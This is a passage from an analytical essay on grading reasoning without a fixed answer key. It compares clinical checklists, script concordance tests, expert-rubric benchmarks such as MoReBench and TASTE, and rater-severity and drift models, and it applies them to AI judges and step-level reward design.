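Their method depends on how the school sets the pass mark. For each station, a straight line predicts the checklist score from the global grade, and the pass mark is the predicted score for a "borderline" grade. If the line predicts 12 points for a fail, 16 for borderline and 20 for a clear pass, the pass mark is 16. So the examiners' overall judgements determine the pass mark even where students pass or fail on their checklist scores.

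One station gave these results for 230 students:

| | Clear pass or better | Borderline | Clear fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the checklist | 166 | 26 | 0 |
| Failed on the checklist | 9 | 22 | 7 |

Pell and colleagues count the borderline students as "not a clear pass". Twenty-six students then passed on the checklist without convincing the examiner, while nine convinced the examiner but failed on the checklist. The index of disparity is

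(26 − 9)² / (0.1 × 230) = 12.6

where 0.1 is the share of mismatched students that the researchers consider tolerable. They recommend investigating any station that scores 4 or more. Over four years, about 15 to 20% of stations showed a substantial disparity, a lopsided split among the borderline students, or both.

An excess of checklist passes can mean that examiners noticed something the list left out, such as unsafe practice or unprofessional behaviour. The most lopsided station in the published examples concerned a doctor's legal responsibilities after a patient's death, the topic closest to the hospital argument. Twenty-five students passed the checklist without a clear pass from the examiner, while four failed the checklist but got a clear pass from the examiner. A quarter of all students got a borderline grade. The usual statistics for this station looked acceptable, and checklist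 scores and global grades shared 61% of their variance. Pell and colleagues suspect that the examiners were unsure what the station was meant to measure.

At another station the imbalance was reversed, with 25 students failing on the checklist despite a clear pass and only eight in the opposite position. A checklist that penalises skilled shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would examiners who apply their own standards. A school can use the index to find stations that need review, but not to determine which of the two scores is wrong.

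It also measures only imbalance, so a station with 30 mismatches in each direction would score zero. The result depends on how borderline students are treated, too. In the table above, no student with a clear fail passed on the checklist, so if the borderline students are left out, the only contradictions are the nine who failed on the checklist, and the imbalance reverses. Low agreement can also be harmless. The weakest match in Khan and Khan's data, with 35% of the variance in common, came from a station where students averaged 98%, which left very little variation for the two scores to share.

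### What a fixed list does to a skilled reasoner

A small invented example shows how a checklist can reverse the order of two people. A list has 20 items, of which six decide the case. A novice doesn't know which six they are and completes every item with a probability of 0.7. An expert completes each decisive item with a probability of 0.95 and each of the others with a probability of 0.3. Their expected scores are:

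- novice: 20 × 0.7 = 14.0
- expert: (6 × 0.95) + (14 × 0.3) = 9.9

On the six decisive items alone, the expert leads by 5.7 to 4.2. If the list keeps all 20 items, the expert comes out ahead only when each decisive item is worth more than

(14 × 0.4) / (6 × 0.25) = 3.7

times as much as an ordinary one. The numerator is the novice's advantage on the ordinary items and the denominator is the expert's advantage on the decisive ones. Adding ten more routine items would raise the required weight to 6.4, so a more thorough list makes the problem worse.

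The same thing can happen with written reasoning. An experienced clinician might reduce the hospital argument to two sentences: "The drug never reached the patient, and the policy leaves the decision to the team. Patients take an honest account better than a later discovery, so tell her." A grader with a list of the original five steps would give this answer three points out of five, because it doesn't mention the tenfold dose or explicitly weigh the patient's worry. A student who wrote out all five steps but misread the policy would get four.

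Step-level supervision in mathematics mostly avoids this penalty, because graders mark the steps a model has written instead of looking for steps on a list. But the rule for combining the marks can introduce another bias. If each step has a 0.95 probability of being correct and the scorer multiplies the probabilities, a five-step argument scores 0.77, while the same argument merged into two steps scores 0.90 if each merged step still gets 0.95. Multiplication therefore favours merging steps, while adding up points favours splitting them. To compare long and short arguments fairly, a grader must be able to tell when one sentence contains the reasoning of several steps.

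Omissions are not always a sign of skill, however. The clinician's two sentences leave out step 4, the value judgement on which the conclusion depends. The clinician may have thought it too obvious to state, or may not have considered it. An examiner in the room could ask. A trainer can also ask a model for the missing step, but its answer may not be what led it to the conclusion. Where people need to check the reasoning, it can make sense to require every step, even from an expert, as long as nobody treats the resulting score as a measure of how good the reasoning is.

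Developers of step graders could use the clinical design to test their own lists for this fault. They could ask law students, junior lawyers and judges to reason through the same cases, remove the names, and score each argument both by its steps and as a whole. If the judges scored highest overall but lowest on steps, the list would need revision before anyone used it as a reward. The graders might still recognise a judge by the prose, so it would help to have someone first rewrite all the arguments in a common style, without adding steps the judges left out.

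## Scoring steps against a panel of experts who disagree

Clinical checklists rely on experts agreeing in advance on what a good performance includes, but the script concordance test does not. *Constructing a question bank based on script concordance approach* credits Charlin and collaborators with developing the test in 2000 to assess clinical reasoning. A candidate reads about a patient whose condition is uncertain, then a possible diagnosis or treatment, then a new piece of information. The candidate marks on a scale from −2 to +2 how the new information changes the case for that diagnosis or treatment. A panel of experts has already answered the same questions, and the spread of their answers is used as the scoring key.

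This test is probably the closest human precedent for step-level supervision without ground truth, because each question isolates one step of reasoning. The main difference is that the examiner writes the steps, so it can't show whether a candidate would have thought of them.

### Credit from a divided panel

*Script Concordance Test in Pharmacology* describes the usual scoring method, under which several answers to the same question may earn credit. The formula is

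credit for an answer = experts who chose it / experts who chose the most popular answer

Suppose a man arrives with chest pain and the doctor suspects a heart attack. The new information is that pressing on his breastbone brings on the same pain. An invented panel of ten might answer as follows:

| Answer | A heart attack is now | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | much less likely | 2 | 0.4 |
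| −1 | less likely | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | as likely as before | 2 | 0.4 |
| +1 | more likely | 1 | 0.2 |
| +2 | much more likely | 0 | 0 |

The expert who chose +1 may have misread the scale, but every candidate who gives that answer still earns 0.2. The ten experts average only 0.68 on their own key. A candidate who predicted the most popular answer to every question would get full marks and outscore most of the panel.

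### What the scores track

Early evidence for the test's validity resembles that for clinical examinations. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland, cites a 2001 study by Brailovsky and colleagues in which scores rose with level of training and predicted later results in oral examinations of clinical reasoning. In *Script concordance test in medical schools in Brazil*, Roberti, Roberti and colleagues (2016) found average scores of 51.6% among pre-clinical students and 63.4% among clinical students.

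The stronger finding is that the scores predict oral results, because this links them to a different kind of assessment. The rise in scores with training shows that students come to answer more like the panel. They may be learning to reason better or picking up the profession's habits, including any bad ones.

The choice of panel also affects the scores. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* compared three panels on a test that 985 French students took in 2019. With 20 members per panel, the median score was 69.1 with a key from residents, 67.1 with one from less experienced physicians and 65.4 with one from experienced physicians. The students may think more like residents. But the formula also gives more partial credit when a panel is divided, so the experienced physicians may just have agreed with one another more. The differences are small,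 and the scores from different panels agreed well, but with a fixed pass mark of 66, the median student would have failed under the experienced physicians' key and passed under the other two.

### The advantage of avoiding extreme answers

In 2013 Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage published a critique of the test. One of their arguments was that candidates could raise their scores without reasoning better, by avoiding the ends of the scale or even by answering 0 to every question.

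Some invented tests show why this can work. Suppose six of ten experts choose the most popular answer to each question. Two choose the answer on either side of it, or, if it is at the end of the scale, three choose the answer next to it and one chooses 0. In the first test, the most popular answer is 0 for four questions, −1 for three and +1 for three. In the second, each of the five answers is the most popular for two questions. The average credit per question is then:

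| Strategy | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always answer 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Know the direction, always choose the extreme | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Know the direction, never choose the extreme | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The last two candidates know the same amount about medicine. On the first test, the cautious one scores 40 points out of 100 higher than the bold one, who scores the same as a candidate who knows nothing and always answers 0.

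*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* replies that the critique reanalysed a single set of scores from a test with an eight-member panel. Earlier work had found that high-stakes tests need at least 15 panel members and that reliability is much worse with fewer than ten. The reply therefore re-examined the problem with three tests that met the 15-member minimum. A larger panel makes the key more stable but doesn't remove the advantage in the example, because that advantage depends on where the popular answers lie.

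Balancing the questions deals with the cause more directly. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* recommends spreading the most popular answers across the whole scale and avoiding labels such as "absolutely contraindicated", which many doctors are reluctant to choose. Lineberry and colleagues recommended a three-point scale, which records only the direction of the change. On the first invented test, that scale would lower the score for always answering 0 only from 0.60 to 0.55, and would remove any credit for judging how strong the evidence is.

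Other scoring methods give credit only for the most popular answer, or more credit the closer an answer is to the panel's average. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, observe that the rival methods reflect different ideas of what the test measures. The average is a sensible key if there is one right answer and the experts estimate it with some error, but if several answers are defensible, the key should credit each of them. Pooling the panel's answers is still common. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, a 2026 study with a panel of 13 geriatricians, states that its scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion rather than with an external standard.

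### Moral reasoning with the verdict left open

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses expert judgement to assess models' moral reasoning without deciding which conclusion is right. The benchmark contains 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI agent has to decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

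The team recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted them from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical strength. The criteria cover five areas: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, weighing considerations against one another, giving helpful guidance, and avoiding harmful advice. A second expert reviewed each rubric and could edit or add criteria, and the research team then checked it. The finished rubrics contain 23,018 criteria. They assess a piece of reasoning as a whole rather than step by step, but many concern moves that a step-level grader would also look for.

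To check the scoring, two experts marked whether answers from three models met each criterion. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. The team's chosen judge model had an F1 score of about 76 out of 100 against the experts' labels, measured on whichever model or type of dilemma it judged least accurately.

This kappa measures agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion, not on whether the criterion belongs in the rubric. Two experts may agree that an answer mentions the patient's privacy but disagree about whether it needed to. HealthBench uses physician-written criteria, and PRBench uses expert-written criteria for law and finance. In both cases, high agreement on whether an answer meets the criteria would not show that other experts would have chosen them.

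Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. One group of experts wrote strong arguments of about 500 words for a randomly assigned conclusion in each of 30 cases, and another group argued for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of arguments scored an average of 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not significant.

But this comparison was unlikely to detect a bias. If one rubric favours telling the truth and another favours protecting a friend, random assignment spreads the favoured conclusions across both groups, so the averages come out about equal. A better test would measure the gap between the two opposing arguments in each case and compare it with the gap between two strong arguments for the same conclusion. The low averages do show that even experts who were trying to argue well fell far short of meeting all the criteria in 500 words.

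### What models scored

Chiu and colleagues graded the reasoning that 14 models wrote before their final answers. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 48% of those on weighing considerations against one another. The first figure partly reflects the scoring method, because a criterion that describes a fault counts as satisfied whenever the fault is absent, even if the response is empty.

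The scores correlated only weakly, from −0.25 to 0.22, with four popular measures of general ability: user preferences, expert-level general questions, competition mathematics and programming. With only 14 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Length also affected the scores. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models spell out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. They note that wordier models also tend to score higher on HealthBench.

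They therefore calculated a second score by dividing each model's result by its average length. On this score, the largest model came first in four of the five families. The correction is severe, because a model that writes twice as much needs twice the original score to tie. Whether a bigger model scores higher on moral reasoning thus depends on how heavily the scoring method penalizes length.

### How much depends on the wording of criteria

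The low scores may also be partly due to the rubrics. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that the benchmark's instructions require each criterion to describe what most good answers would include, without tying it to one line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the criteria against this rule and propose new wording for those that failed, and a second model reviewed the changes. After 44% of the criteria were rewritten, the average score of 13 models, this time for their open-ended answers, rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

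Rewording the criteria changed scores by 18 points, more than the original 12-point gap between the best and worst models. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the benchmark had underestimated the models. Many of the original criteria combined several demands, such as a solution that was both suitable and humane, and an answer that met only one of them got no credit.

But broader criteria are also easier to satisfy. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Answers probably get credit under the new criteria for mentioning a consideration, however poorly they treat it, though the two models may really be almost equally good at moral reasoning. Philosophers would need to grade some of the answers without either rubric to settle this.

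Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics. Those from three leading models covered 84 to 89% of the content of the human rubrics. In 100 cases, the rubrics from 11 models contained 5,748 points that the human rubrics lacked, while the human rubrics contained 2,542 that the models' rubrics lacked. Much of the models' surplus came from two categories, (1) practical wisdom or framing and (2) epistemic humility, which include advice to present the dilemma in a balanced way or to admit uncertainty. In the other three categories (consequences, duties or rights, and role obligations), the counts were nearly equal, at 1,448 and 1,330. So the comparison is good evidence that models know which considerations matter, but much weaker evidence that they find more of them than philosophers do.

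### Researchers who barely agree

*MoReBench* asks experts what good reasoning contains. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks them the simpler question of which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals, with four researchers assigned to each. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team measured agreement between a researcher and the two members of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

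Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time overall, and 68% of the time on judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Discussion may have helped people who already had firm and well-founded views, but it did not produce a general consensus.

For the benchmark, the team kept only pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and the team estimates that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The *TASTE* announcement gives a more direct figure of 83%, from the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

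The best model, Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. The announcement reports that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Together, these figures imply an accuracy of about 23% on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. A result that far below 50% suggests a systematic mistake rather than a lack of information. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the researchers had told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points across models.

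Models released after Fable 5 did not do better. Kimi K3 and Opus 5, for example, both scored within the range expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

The comparison with people needs care too, because the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models could not. In the comments on the announcement, the author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The benchmark also excludes most comparisons on which experts were unsure, so a model could reach 77% and still be no help with the harder ones.

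### Checking an argument against itself

Another way to score steps without an answer key is to check whether each one follows from what came before. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, use a language model only to label whether earlier lines entail a later one, make it plausible, contradict it or have no clear bearing on it. A fixed algorithm then traces each line back to the description of the case. The line passes only if every premise it needs can be traced back as well.

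They tested the method on 40 real cases in children's urology. A model recommended the next clinical step for each case and explained why, and a senior and a junior physician labelled the 305 segments of its reasoning. Ordinary judge models accepted nearly every segment. The published rates imply that the physicians found fault with about 145 segments and that one judge, Qwen3-30B, caught six of them. When the same model only labelled relations between lines for the algorithm, the method caught 51% of the faulty segments but accepted only 59% of the sound ones.

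Kohli and colleagues summarise performance with a measure that heavily penalises one-sided judges. On that measure, the best version of their algorithm scores 0.577 and narrowly beats every direct judge. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.568, and a coin toss would score 0.5. On a simple average of the share of sound segments passed and the share of faulty ones caught, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a direct judge scores 0.65 and the best version of the algorithm 0.58. The choice between them depends on how much worse it is to miss a faulty step than to question a sound one.

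The method also checks whether a step is supported within the text, not whether it is true, as Kohli and colleagues acknowledge. If the hospital argument began with a false account of the policy and reasoned well from it, later lines could pass. Step 4, which says the patient's interest in knowing outweighs her worry, might fail because no earlier line establishes how much either should count. In the medical cases, the algorithm found no usable support for 38 to 46% of segments. Some of those were probably unfounded, but others may have relied on medical knowledge that the model did not state.

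Kohli and colleagues labeled hedged or inconclusive segments as faulty because a doctor shouldn't rely on them without review. That is a reasonable safety rule, but when the evidence is uncertain, a hedge may be the most accurate thing to write, and a system trained on these labels could learn to sound sure anyway.

### Error and legitimate disagreement

Experts may disagree because one of them has made a mistake and would withdraw the judgement after noticing it, or because they weigh the same considerations differently and would still do so after careful discussion. A panel's disagreements are usually of both kinds.

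Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Another 11% came from confusing text or from ambiguity over how far a proposal answered its question. These are mostly errors or faults in the material. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, which is the clearest case of legitimate difference. A further 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Those disagreements have a right answer that nobody knows yet. The rest had other causes.

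Disagreement among experts on the script concordance test has similarly mixed causes. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* reports that its examiners rejected a surprising number of apparently good questions because the panel disagreed. When they reviewed such questions, they found slips in recording answers, ambiguous wording, and some experts who were "simply wrong".

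Averaging cancels independent errors, but it can also hide legitimate disagreement. Suppose the hospital learns that the near-miss patient has canceled treatment before because she feared medical errors, and ten experts mark how this changes the case for telling her. Six choose −1, because the news might drive her away again. Four choose +1, because she would lose all trust if she found out later. The average is −0.2, so a key based on it would give the most credit to 0, which no expert chose. A thousand experts divided in the same proportions would make the average more precise, but the key would still favor 0.

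The script concordance formula does better here, because it gives 1.0 to the first answer and 0.67 to the second. As a training reward, though, it would still teach a model to give the first answer every time, since that earns more. The model would never give the answer that four experts in ten preferred. If two experts in the majority changed their minds, training would push the model to the opposite answer.

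Crediting each step separately can also reward incoherent reasoning. A candidate could side with the cautious experts on one question and the candid ones on the next, and earn high marks for a combination that no expert would defend. Dropping questions that divide the experts avoids this, but it removes legitimate disagreements along with errors, leaving only questions on which experts already agree.

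### Evidence that could separate the two

Asking the same experts again after a few weeks would expose many careless errors, because a slip is unlikely to recur in the same place. It probably wouldn't expose misconceptions, because they should persist just as considered views do.

Giving the experts the facts they missed is a more direct check. If a doctor chose −1 because she had misread the hospital's policy, she should change her answer once she rereads it. Giving the facts in writing is safer than open discussion, where people may also give way to a more confident colleague. Disagreements about what will happen need to be checked differently, by recording each expert's prediction and comparing it with the outcome.

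The pattern of disagreement across questions can also help separate differences in values from errors. Experts who hold different values should split into similar groups whenever a question involves those values, just as Diederich's readers fell into schools of thought about essays. Random errors would not produce such groups, but shared training in a mistaken theory would, so a stable group isn't necessarily legitimate.

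Experimenters can also hold the values fixed and see whether the disagreement goes away. Chiu and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for 150 scenarios under five ethical theories, including Kantian ethics and utilitarianism, to test whether models can reason within a given theory. Experimenters could likewise ask several philosophers to reason as utilitarians about the hospital case. If the philosophers then agree, their original dispute was probably about values. If they still disagree, at least some of the dispute is about the facts or how to apply the theory.

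Finally, a panel could be asked which answer is best at each step and which others would be acceptable from a competent colleague. If the cautious and the candid experts accept each other's answers, a grader can give both full credit while still rejecting +2. If each side considers the other mistaken, the panel has not shown that both answers are defensible, and a trainer who rewards either one is taking a side in their disagreement.

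## Measuring how graders differ and change over time

Two experts can agree about every step of an argument and still give it different scores, because one marks more harshly. Such differences in severity, and their changes over a marking period, are easier to measure than a bias about content. Statistical corrections exist for both. Whether AI trainers need those corrections depends on how they turn scores into rewards.

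### A model that separates raters from writers

Researchers often measure severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989 and Thomas Eckes explains in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). A facet is anything in an assessment that affects scores systematically, such as the writer, the criterion or the rater. For each score k on the scale, the model predicts the odds that a rater gives k and not the score just below it:

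ln(chance of k / chance of k − 1) = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

Ability belongs to the writer, difficulty to the task or criterion, and severity to the rater. The threshold measures how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to score k. All four are in logits (log-odds units), so one extra logit of severity divides the odds of getting score k rather than k − 1 by about 2.7.

Suppose two writers with an ability of 1 logit hand in equally good essays. The scale runs from 1 to 4, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds for scores of 2, 3 and 4 are −2, 0 and 2. One essay goes to a lenient rater with a severity of −1 and the other to a severe rater with a severity of +1. For the lenient rater, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1 − 0 − (−1) − 2 = 0, so the two scores are equally likely. For the severe rater they are 1 − 0 − 1 − 2 = −2, which makes a 3 about 7.4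 times as likely as a 4. The full predictions are:

| Rater | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.1% | 6% | 47% | 47% | 3.4 |
| Severe | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% | 2.5 |

If the pass mark is 3, the first writer has a 94% chance of passing and the second has a 50% chance.

In practice the analyst estimates the other quantities from the scores. This works only if the raters' workloads overlap, directly or through other raters. If Ann marks only the morning's candidates and Ben only the afternoon's, Ben's lower scores could mean he is severe or his candidates are weak. With enough overlap, the model can estimate the score each candidate would have received from an average rater.

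The basic model gives each rater a single severity for all works and criteria. It also can't detect severity that all the raters share unless the analyst supplies an outside standard, because it measures raters against each other.

Even trained raters can differ greatly in severity. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, analysed how 29 trained and licensed raters marked 1,359 candidates' writing in a test of German for university applicants. The most severe and most lenient raters were 4.26 logits apart, about a third of the distance between the best and worst candidates. For the same candidate and criterion, the most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were about 70 times the most severe rater's.

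The raters were fairly consistent across candidates but much less consistent across criteria. Eckes also cites McNamara's advice that training should aim to make each rater self-consistent and leave differences in severity to statistical correction. That advice suits a rater who is equally strict on every criterion, but a rater who is strict only about grammar needs a separate correction for each one.

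### How human raters drift

A rater's standards can change in ways that an average score does not reveal. Suppose three raters once gave five essays the scores they deserved, which were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A month later, they mark five essays of the same quality:

| Rater | Later scores | Average | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | Severity |
| Ben | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | Use of the scale |
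| Carla | 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 | 3.0 | Accuracy |

An analyst can detect Ann's drift by estimating each rater's severity separately for each period. Detecting Ben's drift requires counting how often he uses each score, and detecting Carla's requires comparing her scores with those of experts or other raters.

Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting Differential Rater Functioning over Time (DRIFT)*, simulated raters whose severity changed by a known amount and checked whether a many-facet Rasch model recovered the change. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, reports that critics found the simulations unrealistic because each contained only one pattern of drift. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, then studied real scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement English literature exam. As scoring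 went on, some raters' accuracy changed significantly, and others changed how they used the scale.

Park also reviews an influential study by Congdon and McQueen (2000), in which 16 raters marked the work of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days. The researchers fitted the model to each day's marks separately and found that individual raters' severity differed significantly between days. They recommended estimating severity anew for each day.

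Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tested whether telling raters about their drift would reduce it, using an essay from California's Golden State Examination. They estimated raters' severity in five successive periods and gave the results to table leaders, who each supervised a group of raters and passed the feedback on. The raters drifted towards the average, but they might have done so without feedback. The planned comparison with raters who received none failed, probably because information spread among the table leaders.

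Other studies found little drift. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, examined severity drift, avoidance of extreme scores and the role of experience. They found very little change in accuracy over the marking of national examinations in England, according to Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017) in *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*. A University of Bristol report, *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), analysed checks on people marking 14-year-olds' English writing. By the fifth check on the shorter task, experienced markers had become a quarter of a mark more lenient, and new markers half a mark. Both groups had started too severe, so the drift brought them closer to the expert panel's marks. But the markers knew they could lose their jobs because of the checks, so they may have been more careful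 than usual.

### When drift changes results

A statistically significant drift may be too small to matter, especially in a study with thousands of scores. Corey Palermo, Michael Bunch and Kirk Ridge of the scoring company Measurement Incorporated followed a school testing programme in several American states from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable. Raters became slightly more severe on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly more severe or moderately more lenient, depending on the trait being scored. The cumulative effect on a student's final result was less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

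This is reassuring for a programme that combines many items and raters, because their drifts can partly offset each other, but less so for anyone who relies on one rater. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), a study of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014, found that individual raters' severity and consistency varied too much from year to year to predict easily. Corrections for severity also go out of date. Park describes a study of a clinical skills examination by Harik and colleagues (2009), in which such corrections worked for a month or two but were useless or even harmful after five or six months.

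Park's simulations suggest that a loss of discrimination, the ability to tell good work from bad, reduces classification accuracy more than a change in severity does. When some simulated raters became stricter or more lenient, the model sorted essays into the right categories almost as often as before, while changes in discrimination had a larger effect. But the model estimated each rater's standards and adjusted for them, so an examiner who averages raw scores would not get the same protection from severity drift.

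### Anchor papers and rescoring

Examination boards monitor markers with anchor papers, also called seeds, which experts have scored in advance. A review for England's exam regulator by NFER, an educational research charity, describes how boards mix seeds into on-screen marking at regular intervals. Markers can't tell which papers are seeds, and many of them mark the same ones, so the board can compare markers with one another as well as with the expert mark.

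Bramley and Dhawan (2010) analysed seeds from 276 examination papers or components and found that consistent differences in severity between markers contributed less to the variation in marks than differences between seeds did, and much less than random error. But few of these papers required essays. The review also notes that boards use few seeds and may choose unusually awkward ones, and that the expert mark can be wrong. In an essay subject, a marker who disagrees with the expert mark on a seed may have drifted or may hold a defensible view that the experts rejected.

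A checker who can see the original mark tends to agree with it more closely. Baird and colleagues studied 567 markers of English school-leaving examinations, who worked in 110 teams. On papers with a holistic mark scheme, the median gap between marker and checker was 2.7% of the available marks when experts had scored the paper in advance, and 2.0% when a supervisor rescored it with the marker's score in view. When accuracy was measured against the expert marks, differences between teams accounted for 16% of the unexplained variation, and differences between markers in the same team for 6%. A supervisor can evidently pass their own standard on to a whole team, whose members then agree with one another and look reliable.

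Examiners can also check for drift by rescoring old papers and comparing the new scores with the old ones. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, explain why the simple version of this check can indicate drift where none exists. Suppose 800 of 1,000 papers deserve a 2 and the others a 1, and raters score 80% of papers correctly on both occasions. On the first occasion, 320 papers get a 1, but half of them deserve a 2. If examiners then rescore 50 papers that got a 1 and 50 that got a 2, the average rises from 1.50 to about 1.63 without any change in standards.

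The remedy is to compare the new scores with those a second rater gave on the first occasion to papers with the same initial score. In the example, that rater would also have given a 2 to half of the papers first scored 1, so the comparison correctly shows no drift. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same problem arises when a developer compares an automated scoring system with its successor.

### An audit of twelve AI graders

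An AI judge doesn't get tired, but its developer can replace it with a new version overnight. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied this field's methods to 12 judge models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, are no longer current. The 12 models scored 2,377 essays, three times each. Of these, 977 were practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination, with five criteria worth up to 200 points each. The other 1,400 were by American school students, and two trained people had scored each one. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the audit cost about $460 in model use.

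On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. The 219-point gap between them, on a 1,000-point scale, is equivalent to more than one 40-point level on every criterion. Yet all 12 judges' scores had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, with 0.50 for Llama 3.3 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6. Taking the same number of points off every essay does not change a judge's correlation, so a developer who selects judges by correlation will not notice their severity.

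The human scores came from websites where students submit essays for correction, and there is no record of who marked them. The estimate that the judges were too severe by 189 points is therefore uncertain, but the spread between judges doesn't depend on the human scores. On the American essays, the judges' average scores were spread over 15 to 33% of the scale, while the gap between the two trained people was about 1% or less. Scores from 11 judges will naturally span a wider range than scores from two people, but on the fairer measure of standard deviation, the judges' spread was still 8 to 15 times the human one.

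Severity also depended on the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, about 95% of pairs of judges kept the same severity order with the Portuguese rubric, but only about 78% did with the English one. Asking for one overall score instead of five criterion scores changed some judges' severity by up to 0.8 standard deviations, so a correction estimated for whole answers may not work for individual steps.

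Some judges were also severe on some essays and lenient on others. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because an extreme human score is probably partly due to chance. For the American essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by sorting the essays by the first human grader's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the second's. On two of the four essay sets, every judge still became more severe as quality rose. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

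### New versions, repeated calls and halo

The audit contained five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all of them:

| Change of model | Shift on the 1,000-point scale |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | 45 points more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | 133 points more severe |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 19 points more severe |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points more lenient |
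| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points more severe |

Agreement with human scores changed as well as severity in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had expected "silent drift", in which severity changes but agreement does not. The models ran on Amazon's servers, so changes in the serving software may have contributed to the shifts. Sunkavalli also lost access to Sonnet 4 during the study.

Rescoring 20 anchor essays with both versions gave at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, took about 100 essays. In the audit, the difference between two versions' scores had a standard deviation of at least 47 points across essays. At 47 points, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 47/√20, or about 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points,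 about a quarter of the shift.

Repeated calls made the scores stable but not accurate. Nine of the twelve judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between calls came from the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's word choices are. But on three of the four American essay sets, the best judge came no closer to a human score than a second trained person did.

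Correcting for severity helped more, but its benefit was limited. Without correction, the judges' typical error on the Brazilian essays was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 10 human-scored essays, reduced the error to 167 points, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. With a pass mark of 600 and the human verdict taken as correct, the most severe of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% but wrongly passed 16%.

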